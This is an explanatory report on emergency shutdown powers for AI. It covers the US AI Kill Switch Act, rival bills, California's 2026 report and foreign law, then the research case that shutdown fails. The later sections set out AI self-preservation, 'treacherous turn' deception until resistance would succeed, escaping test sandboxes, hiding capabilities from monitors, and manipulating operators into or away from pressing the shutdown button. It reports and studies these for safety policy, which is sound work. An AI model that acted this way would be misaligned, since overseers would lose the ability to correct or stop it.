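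An operator who can throttle a system can act on much weaker evidence of an emergency than one who can only shut it down. Suppose, for illustration, that a full shutdown would cost $50 million in lost business and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the emergency were real. An operator who weighs only these sums, and has no milder option, should shut the system down once the chance of a real emergency passes 5%. If throttling would cost $2 million and prevent 40% of the harm, it is worth doing above 0.5%, and shutdown becomes the better choice above 8%.

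That advantage shrinks as the danger grows. If the possible harm were $100 billion, shutdown would be the better choice once the probability of that harm exceeded 0.08%. Throttling first and escalating later also takes time, so it is a poor choice if the system could put itself beyond reach within the hour. Graduated measures are thus most useful for serious but limited harms. For irreversible catastrophes, they mainly help by slowing a system down while somebody decides whether to stop it.

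### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), U.S. House bill H.R. 9917, would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary of Homeland Security would administer it through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The analysis here uses the draft published by Lieu's office, which is dated 13 July, ten days before the bill was introduced.

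The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, priced at US cloud rates. It applies to a company only if the company operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned a combined $500 million or more in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

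The first test sets a high threshold. At an illustrative price of $2 per H100 chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough for roughly a hundred times the computation at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computation and still stay below the threshold.

The revenue test raises a different problem because a new model has no sales history. A company that released a model in March 2027 would have no 2026 revenue from it, so on a literal reading the duty could not apply until January 2028. On a looser reading, "such technology" covers all the large models the company sells, and an established developer would qualify immediately. The Secretary could settle this, since the bill instructs CISA to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

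Neither test depends on who developed the model, so a cloud company that hosted someone else's open-weight model could be covered by the bill if it earned enough from the service. An order to that company would apply only to its own service.

Within the same 90 days, CISA would issue a rule obliging each company to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from running inference;
- end users' access to it;
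- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the model down.

The Secretary must consider requiring throttling, disabling single capabilities and falling back to an earlier version, but none of these is on this compulsory list. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* therefore goes further than the Act's text when it lists reduced computing power among the abilities companies would have to maintain. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A weak rule could leave companies with few options between blocking some users and blocking everyone.

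The list also focuses on models in use. The phrase "shut down such technology" might cover a training run, but the bill does not define it. A company could follow the rule and still have no rehearsed way to stop a model in training.

### Incidents, orders and penalties

The government's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which must occur outside red-teaming (attacks on a system by testers looking for flaws) and other structured testing. There are four kinds. In the first, unintended conduct by the AI causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. In the second, someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down. In the third, an AI system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not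 intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

Only the first kind requires that someone be harmed. The last is very broad, because agents fairly often do things nobody asked for and the bill sets no minimum level of seriousness. An official could in principle treat an office assistant deleting the wrong files as a loss of control. The main limit on overuse is the requirement that orders be proportionate.

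Human misuse is harder to classify as an incident, and a dangerous ability alone does not count as one. If a terrorist persuades a model to help design a weapon, the model may be doing exactly what its user wants. The resulting deaths could make this an incident, but before any deaths occurred, officials would have to argue that helping the terrorist was a goal the developer or operator did not intend.

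A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That may be quick enough for investigators and for other companies that want to avoid the same mistake, but it is too slow to trigger an emergency response. The Secretary can act before the report arrives, though someone else would have to alert the Secretary to the incident.

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident "has occurred". The company carries out the order, and Anadolu Agency notes that the bill gives Homeland Security no direct access to the company's servers. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied, all "as soon as practicable". CISA then checks compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic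 review. The bill sets no deadline in hours for the Secretary's decision or for the shutdown.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force during that process. The Secretary must decide within five days, or the petition fails. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. These rules keep shutdowns fast because a company cannot delay one merely by petitioning the Secretary. They offer less protection against a mistaken order, which has no automatic expiry date.

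Civil penalties can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company just above the revenue test, 25 days at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from the technology. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could lose less by paying the fine than by closing its main product. Fines also come only after notice and a chance for a hearing. In an emergency, the Secretary's stronger tool would be to refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to compel compliance.

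A clause on technical defects weakens the duty further. The bill does not count a breach caused by a defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. On a literal reading, a company whose switch failed during an emergency could repair it three weeks later and face no penalty. The clause makes sense for a late form or a faulty log, but Congress could exclude failures of the shutdown mechanism.

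The bill does not require companies to test their switches before an emergency. CISA must publish shutdown standards within 180 days, but these are voluntary, and the agency's compulsory check comes after a company confirms that it has carried out an order. The campaign group 5 Calls tells supporters in *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* that companies would have to submit systems for testing before deployment, but the bill's published text contains no such requirement.

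Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill is still in committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. The November elections may have improved the prospects for a successor. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that kill switches could attract supermajorities in both chambers, though he is unsure. A bill may need that much support because President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

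### Applying the bill to an escape during a test

A hypothetical developer earns $2 billion a year from its existing chatbots and has trained a new, unreleased model with $150 million of computing. Staff give the model a hacking exercise inside a sealed environment. By 1.30 p.m. it is probing the environment's limits, and at 2 p.m. it gets out and starts breaking into another company's servers.

The model passes the $100 million test, so it is covered technology. It is less clear whether the developer is a covered entity, because it operates the model but has not made it available to anyone else or earned anything from it. If the definition applies model by model, the developer is covered for its chatbots but exempt for the escaped model. The Secretary would then need a looser reading of the definition, or a new rule, to cover the developer for that model.

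A court might or might not treat the break-in as a covered incident. It looks like a loss of control, since nobody intended the model to attack a real company, but the bill excludes conduct during structured testing from its definitions of both a covered incident and a loss-of-control scenario. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the government could reasonably argue that a model moving through another company's servers has left any such environment. The developer could answer that "other structured testing" has no such condition attached, and that everything the model did followed from the exercise.

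Even a Secretary who won both arguments could not have acted at 1.30, when there was strong evidence that something was about to go wrong but no incident had occurred. By 2 p.m. the Secretary could begin consulting two other officials while the model continued its attack. If the developer's staff do not stop the model, the bill provides no way to stop it before the harm begins.

The bill most clearly supports an order when a large commercial model misbehaves while customers are using it. Its sponsors claim broader coverage, and Lieu's office says it addresses both OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the action against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But OpenAI's model escaped from a test, so the same dispute over structured testing would arise. Officials acted against the Anthropic models because of what they could do, and the bill does not treat ability as an incident.

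Fairly small changes would close most of the gap. Congress could end the testing exclusion for a system once it affects computers outside the test, and extend the shutdown duty to unreleased models that pass the compute test. It could also allow orders based on evidence of a "credible risk", a phrase the bill already uses to describe when graduated measures should apply. The last change would reduce legal certainty the most, because officials would be stopping systems based on a prediction.

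### Other bills in Congress

Two other federal proposals include an emergency power. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would set up federal oversight of frontier AI more generally. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, the bill's emergency authority applies only to catastrophic risks, such as the risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries. That threshold is higher than ten deaths, but the word "risk" could allow the government to act before anyone dies.

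According to the post, if companies had to report every escape, developers could no longer quietly repair the test environment and move on, which would put pressure on them to build models that do not try to escape. But they might instead end up with models that try only when nobody is watching, and outsiders would see reports fall in either case. A shutdown law that relies on companies to report incidents has the same weakness.

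Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from Bureau of AI, a blog on managing AI risk, officials could stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". This wording might cover the escaping model at 1.30 p.m., before the AI Kill Switch Act's more definite triggers would be met. Bureau of AI objects that the phrase does not specify what evidence officials need, so whoever holds the power would have to work out what it means under pressure.

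Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on finding, identifying and controlling AI agents. The guidance would explain how organisations can keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their networks and withdraw any agent's access at any time, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into their purchases, but the guidance would be voluntary for everyone else.

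Under this bill, the organisation whose network the agent has entered controls the switch. It can act without contacting the developer, which helps when the agent runs on an open-weight model or nobody knows who built it. But it must first notice the agent, and it can only expel the agent from its own network, so the agent may carry on elsewhere. The bill therefore complements a power over developers. Gottheimer's announcement mentions no power for the government to order a shutdown.

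### California, from SB 1047 to the 2026 report

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. An early version of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large new model. The final version defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training as well as every copy and derivative under the developer's control. The bill therefore covered the period before release, which the federal bill largely does not.

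SB 1047 would have left the decision to shut down a model to its developer, whose safety protocol had to set out the conditions for a shutdown. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, according to the California Legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that rules based on the size and cost of models could give the public false confidence because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His objection applies equally to the $100 million test in the AI Kill Switch Act.

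The law he signed the following year, SB 53, relies on disclosure and incident reports instead. According to the text Counsel Stack reproduces, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

After the agent incidents of summer 2026, Newsom issued an executive order in September that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The report recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that developers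 have independently verified plans for shutting down their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Officials could give such an order if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to the summary of the report in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance.

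This trigger would suit the escaping model much better, since officials could act on a serious risk without waiting for harm. A shutdown might still come too late. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system, so officials would first have to establish that it had refused. The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but a developer could meet the deadline and still leave the state unaware of Tuesday's escape until Thursday afternoon. An emergency power needs a way for companies to alert officials during the emergency.

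The report also recommends letting California cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and requiring developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. Such a cap would limit a kind of research across many companies rather than an individual system, which would bring the state closer to the selective halts that MIRI's researchers describe.

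None of this is law yet. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Bureau of AI reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, intends to work with them from January. The California Attorney General's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* describes a separate ballot initiative that proposed a state commission with the power to issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, to delay an increase in an AI system's capabilities.

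### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains two powers to stop AI systems. The first covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps run an electricity grid. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Whoever uses the system controls the button, and pressing it does not affect copies that other customers run.

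The second power covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and most agents. The European Commission may request that a developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it where the Commission considers this necessary and appropriate. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The procedure resembles product regulation, with evaluations and a formal dialogue, and has no deadline measured in hours. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the escaping model would probably fall outside it, much as it falls outside the American bill.

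In Britain, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a general emergency law. It allows temporary regulations when an event that has happened or is about to happen threatens serious damage to human welfare, for instance by causing deaths or disrupting energy or communications. The regulations can prohibit activities and requisition property. They lapse after 30 days, and Parliament must approve them within seven days of their being laid before it. The government could therefore act quickly and before the harm occurs, but the Act does not require AI companies to have a working way to shut down their systems when ordered.

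China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a company to suspend a service if its violations are serious or it refuses to correct them. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they normally wouldn't apply to an internal test. Officials could use this power against a dangerous chatbot, although the rules treat suspension mainly as a penalty for breaking the law.

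### Who has to prove that the switch works

The measures differ most in how soon they allow someone to act and whether anyone checks the mechanism beforehand.

| Measure | Target | Trigger | Speed | Proof in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Large commercial models | An incident that has occurred | No deadline in hours; appeals to the department do not suspend the order | None required |
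| Stop Rogue AI Act (introduced) | Agents on an organisation's network | The organisation's own judgement | Whenever the organisation acts | NIST guidance on monitoring |
| California's 2026 report (not law) | Models from large developers | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Immediate, subject to a court injunction | Developers must demonstrate the capability |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Large models, including in training | Conditions the developer set | "Promptly" | Yearly outside audit of compliance |
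| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One system in use | The overseer's judgement | Immediate | Assessment of the system before sale |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models on the European market | The Commission's judgement that a restriction is necessary | No deadline in hours | No shutdown test |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Activities and property in general | An emergency under way or about to happen | As soon as ministers make regulations | None |
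| China's generative AI rules | Public services | Serious violation or refusal to correct one | No deadline in hours | No shutdown test |

A written plan is weak evidence that a company can stop a model. Bureau of AI recommends recording how each important system can be disabled, who can do it, how long it takes and what else would fail. It suggests rehearsing the decision on paper, then disabling the system in a live drill where feasible. A useful drill would include the copies that cloud partners run and confirm that hospitals and other essential users can move to a fallback. Among the American proposals, California's comes closest to requiring such a drill, but the demonstration it calls for could be anything from a slide presentation to a timed shutdown.

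Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. This is a little unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which does require companies to have the technical means and lets CISA inspect them. The criticism is stronger when a company cannot or will not comply, because the Secretary could fine the company or go to court, but neither step physically stops a computer. Colgan and colleagues conclude that cutting power from the grid is at best a weak backstop, partly because backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. They think a power shutdown would be most wanted for a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify.

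## The case that shutdown fails when it is most needed

The shutdown laws proposed in Washington and Sacramento assume that a system will stop once an official orders a shutdown and the company obeys. That is a fair assumption about a chatbot or an office agent, but many AI safety researchers think it fails for systems capable of causing an irreversible catastrophe. Such a system might become dangerous faster than anyone could respond, and it would have an incentive to keep people from switching it off.

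In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) suggested that switching off an advanced system may be no easier than beating the champion Go program AlphaGo at Go.

### A takeoff too fast for any response

The speed argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

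Bostrom turned this into an argument about timing in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the blog essay *The Intelligence Explosion*, he distinguished a slow takeoff lasting decades, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one lasting minutes to days. He did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought people should take the faster ones seriously. The speed matters for shutdown because people have only a limited period in which they both want to stop the system and can. Before then the system seems too weak to justify the disruption, and afterwards it can outmanoeuvre anyone who tries to stop it. That period might last years in a slow takeoff but could last only a couple of days in a fast one.

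MIRI's essay *The Problem*, which argues that AI could cause human extinction, gives reasons to expect AI to pass through the range of human ability quickly. Developers can add computing power far more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain, and an AI that helps with AI research speeds up its own improvement. MIRI's preferred example is Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Go lends itself to fast progress, though, because a program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything in the physical world.

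A superintelligence might also act very quickly. MIRI suggests imagining, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. For such a system, the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its staff to identify a false alarm would be equivalent to about seven months of work, and the 48 hours in California's proposed reporting rule to about 55 years.

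MIRI concedes that thinking ten thousand times faster does not mean inventing things ten thousand times faster, because experiments and construction take time. The speed argument is therefore strongest for harm that a system can do entirely through computers, such as breaking into networks or copying itself, and weaker for plans that need factories. The argument also depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

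Deciding when to act is a problem even in a slower takeoff. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* compares AI with a pandemic, which is easiest to stop early, when few people have died and strong measures look absurd. The post responded to an online warning about AI whose author soon retracted it as "rash and ill-conceived", but the post's question about which signals would justify pulling the plug doesn't depend on that warning.

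### One chance to get it right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, make a related argument that does not require a fast takeoff. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when it could do both if it preferred to. Researchers can only test their methods Before, but the methods have to work After, when a failure leaves nobody alive to learn from it.

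They illustrate this with the example of a co-worker, Bob, in online material that *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduces. Someone considering making Bob dictator of the country might first test him as mock dictator of a town. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can remove him, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. Similarly, tests on an AI that cannot take over don't show what it would do if it could.

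A shutdown drill can show that the staff know the procedure, that the credentials work and that every cloud partner responds. But a drill on a system too weak to interfere with the shutdown cannot show whether a stronger system would interfere.

In the discussion under that post, an alignment researcher objects that there will be many Bobs. Companies will give each generation of AI somewhat more responsibility than the last, so a Bob might run a real town, then a province, before anyone let him run the country. For the catastrophe to come without warning, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expects increasingly large failures along the way, and argues that if people ignored them, humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all".

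Other commenters reply that developers will fix the failures they can see and then meet one they have never been able to test for. Both sides could be right, because earlier failures may reveal much about how AI systems go wrong while the final step may still contain something new. They disagree mostly about how different that final step will be. A review in Lawfare lists what happens before the first superhuman system among the questions the book leaves open.

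*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes approaching alignment in small steps. People would align a system only slightly more capable than themselves, and that system would then build a slightly more capable successor that people could still trust. But errors could accumulate. If each step had an independent 99% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, and nobody could correct a mistake, fifty steps in a row would succeed about 61% of the time. The ability to stop and go back after a bad step would improve those odds considerably.

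### Why a capable system would avoid the switch

Speed matters more because a dangerous system might not let people turn it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The robot will fail if someone switches it off on the way; as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A sufficiently intelligent robot would work this out and disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

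The same reasoning applies to curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. Researchers call avoiding shutdown an instrumental goal, meaning one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Steve Omohundro described self-preservation this way in 2008. MIRI adds that a system can try to avoid shutdown without human-like desires or emotions, as long as it keeps steering towards an outcome and finds ways around obstacles. The same ability makes it useful for long and difficult tasks.

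A system with an incentive to avoid shutdown may behave well until it is likely to succeed in resisting. Suppose a system cares only about staying in operation. If it behaves well, there is an 80% chance that its operators will keep it running. If it tries to disable its switch and fails, they will certainly shut it down. Resisting is therefore worthwhile only if the attempt has more than an 80% chance of success. The system would behave well when its chance was 70% and resist once the chance reached 85%. Its goal would be the same throughout, so its long record of good behaviour would give its operators false reassurance.

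Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when a system acts nice until an opportunity arises and then changes its behavior. MIRI considers this strategy obvious enough that even fairly unintelligent people can manage it. It makes monitoring less reliable, because a system that expects people to shut it down if it seems dangerous has a reason to seem harmless.

By the same calculation, if the operators planned to replace the system next month, with only a 10% chance of keeping it, an attempt with a 15% chance of success would be worthwhile. Most such attempts would fail, and people would see them, which could serve as a warning. A commenter on the non-review makes a similar point about an AI that expects stronger rivals to arrive soon. How much warning people get may depend on how long the systems are willing to wait.

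The argument also assumes that a system pursues its goals consistently, which today's language models may not do. Their behaviour depends on their training, the task, and instructions from several people. Some experiments have found models interfering with shutdown, but a critic commenting on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* cites a follow-up by the researcher Neel Nanda, which found that the models in one well-known case were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do. Because the theory is about more capable systems that pursue goals more consistently, confusion in current models doesn't support it and isn't strong evidence against it.

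### Trying to design the incentive away

If the problem is an incentive, developers might be able to remove it. *Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the aim as an advanced AI that suspends itself safely when someone presses a button, and neither objects to the button nor tries to stop anyone from pressing it. Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, named the wider property and also wanted a corrigible system to pass this behaviour on to any new systems it built.

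In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why it isn't enough for a shutdown button to switch an AI between two sets of preferences, one for normal work and one for shutting down cleanly. While the AI still has its working preferences, it expects a worse result by those preferences if someone presses the button, so it has a reason to prevent the press or delete the code behind the button.

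A programmer might then combine the two into a single score that rewards work if nobody has pressed the button and rewards a clean shutdown if somebody has. If the AI expects 10 points from working and 4 from shutting down, it will try to keep people away from the button. If the programmer raises the reward for shutdown to 10, the AI has no reason to influence the choice either way. But if a project then goes badly and the AI expects only 7 points from working, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. The programmer would have to adjust the reward for shutdown every time the points the AI expected from working changed.

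Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, showed that the difficulty is more general. He was looking for agents that meet three conditions:

- they shut down when someone presses the button;
- they do not try to prevent or cause the press;
- they otherwise pursue their goals competently.

Thornley proved three theorems suggesting that agents with some innocent-looking properties will often try to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. He presents the theorems as a guide to finding a solution, since they indicate which assumptions it would have to drop, and they do not prove that the problem is insoluble.

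His later proposal drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent would prefer doing more work to less before a given shutdown time, but would have no preference between shutting down on Monday and on Friday. Unlike the balanced scores in the earlier example, this lack of preference would persist even if one outcome improved slightly. A setback at work would therefore give the agent no reason to seek or avoid the button. Developers would still have to train a powerful system to have these preferences and keep them.

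Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about that last step. They held workshops on the problem with several mathematicians, and nobody came up with a really good idea. In passages reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, they call corrigibility "anti-natural", because training for intelligence rewards getting around obstacles, and a programmer's safeguards are obstacles too. A model might also learn behaviour that looks like corrigibility in training but no longer does once the model becomes more capable.

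A few workshops are weak evidence that a problem is intractable, and the MIRI researchers acknowledge that the world has put far less effort into this one than into string theory. Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, thinks earlier attempts went wrong by treating corrigibility as a limit on some other goal. That other goal gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown. He proposes making corrigibility the only goal and training models by rewarding their willingness to shut down or give up power. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, essentially no one had yet tested the idea.

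### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a more hopeful approach, asking when a machine would have an incentive to let a person switch it off. They found that this incentive depends on the machine being uncertain about what the person wants.

Their off-switch game has one human and one robot, which aims to do what is best for the human. The robot is considering an action but does not know how valuable it would be to her. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same set-up as a game in which Nature first chooses the action's value, which only the human knows.

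Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. If it acts without waiting, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it waits and she always chooses correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Her veto adds 4 points, so a robot that maximizes her expected value will not disable the switch.

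The table repeats the calculation for a more confident robot, and for a human who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time regardless of the stakes.

| Chance that the action is harmful | Robot acts at once | Robot waits; human never errs | Robot waits; human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 2% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

If the human never errs, a robot does at least as well by waiting for her decision as by acting without it. The benefit of waiting is 4 points when the robot sees a 20% chance of harm, 0.4 points when it sees a 2% chance, and zero when it is certain the action is safe. If the human sometimes errs, the robot that sees a 20% chance of harm still waits, while the two more confident robots do better by bypassing her. At a 20% chance of harm, the robot should defer to anyone who errs less than a third of the time. At 2%, it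 should defer only to someone who errs less than about 4% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

**Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).**

π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value to her rises, and E[π′] is the average of π′. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her decisions track her interests. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. The robot waits when Δ is positive and follows its own best guess when Δ is negative.

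A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child shut it off. This is a problem for shutdown because a very capable AI might come to treat all people much as the car treats the toddler. It would have little uncertainty about what people want and would model them as prone to error, and deferring to them has the least value when both conditions hold.

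Designers could deliberately keep the machine uncertain about the human's wishes, but this would make it less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows as the machine has more actions to choose from. They also note that in their game the machine learns about those wishes only from the human's decision. If it could learn about them in other ways, it might disable the switch, study the human for a while and then decide for itself.

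The game also assumes that the robot is trying to do what is best for the human, which developers do not yet know how to guarantee. A robot whose only goal is to make paperclips gains nothing from letting her veto its actions, however unsure it is about her preferences. The result shows why a robot that is trying to help has reason to accept correction when it is unsure, but not how to control a robot with the wrong goal.

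### Making shutdown the goal

A more unusual proposal is to make shutdown the AI's goal, on the assumption that a powerful AI will pursue its goal relentlessly. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this idea, which the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others, had explored earlier. The AI's primary objective would be to get itself shut down. It would turn to a secondary objective, the useful work people built it to do, only if it failed at the first.

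The AI would run inside two sandboxes, or sealed computing environments, one within the other. Developers would make the outer sandbox as strong as possible. They would deliberately make the inner one weak enough for any system with worrying abilities to escape, and put a simple shutdown button just outside it. An AI too weak to reach the button would carry on with its work, while a dangerously strong one would reach it and press it.

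This design is attractive because it reverses the incentive to appear harmless. With ordinary monitoring, developers have to catch a system that may be hiding its abilities, but a shutdown-seeking system gains by using them where developers can see the result. Developers could also add the shutdown goal on top of other safety measures.

Conitzer considers many ways it could go wrong. The AI might choose a destructive way of ensuring its own shutdown, or first build other AI systems to check that the shutdown had worked. It might delay while it rearranged the world to make its plan more certain to succeed. Earlier training to complete every task could lead it to finish the secondary objective first, possibly by making large changes to the world. Society might come to depend on a system that worked for years and then suddenly reached the button. He also discusses a stranger possibility, based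 on theories of rational choice in which an agent treats its own decision as evidence about what similar agents will do. An AI that reasoned this way might help other AI systems shut down, in the hope that they would do the same for it.

He is less worried that the AI would waste all its time trying to escape, because developers could make giving up and working clearly the better choice after a short attempt.

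The most serious objection may be that people would restart the system. After a shutdown, a company could strengthen the inner sandbox and run the same system again, and competitors might push each other to keep doing so. In that case, the valve would have detected the danger but not prevented it.

Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which the method would provably prevent a dangerous AI:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
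2. Developers test a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
3. That system does escape and press the button immediately.
4. People then stop building stronger AI.

A fast takeoff could break the second assumption if AI skipped the intermediate level. The third requires developers to instil a goal reliably, a problem the earlier designs failed to solve. The fourth is that a halt takes place. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and warns that his proposal should not give anyone false confidence. The proposal would be valuable as a clear signal to stop, if the world were prepared to act on one.

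### Why a switch can fail and still be necessary

Together, the speed and incentive arguments give good reason to think that emergency shutdown is not sufficient. If a misaligned superintelligence existed, its operators would probably learn of the danger late and face an opponent that had planned for a shutdown attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example, reported in The Spectator, of a system that copies itself everywhere, leaving nothing in particular to turn off. The case against relying on shutdown depends on such systems being possible and on developers failing to make them corrigible, but it does not require certainty about either.

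A switch could still be necessary, because less capable systems will probably come first, and some of them could cause terrible harm while people can still stop them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that one of these earlier systems causes an irreversible catastrophe unless someone shuts it down, and that emergency shutdown works 90% of the time. If the world gets through that stage, suppose it then faces a 50% chance of catastrophe from a superintelligence that the switch can't stop. The chance of getting through both stages is 40% without a switch (0.8 × 0.5) and 49% with one (0.98 × 0.5).

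The switch is worth having in this example even though it always fails against the worst system. But the benefit could disappear if the switch made developers and governments feel safer and take more risks. If that raised the second danger from 50% to 60%, the overall chance of success would fall to about 39%, slightly worse than with no switch. Sceptics therefore have good reason to object when a company or politician offers a kill switch as grounds for continuing without slowing down.

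Stopping development before the second stage would make a much larger difference. If a halt removed the danger from superintelligence for as long as it lasted, the chance of getting through would be 98% with emergency shutdown and 80% without it. This is why MIRI can strongly doubt that a superintelligence could be switched off and still call an off switch for AI development the international community's top priority. A halt imposed early enough would only have to restrain companies and governments, which need large data centres and, unlike a superintelligence, cannot outthink everyone trying to inspect them.

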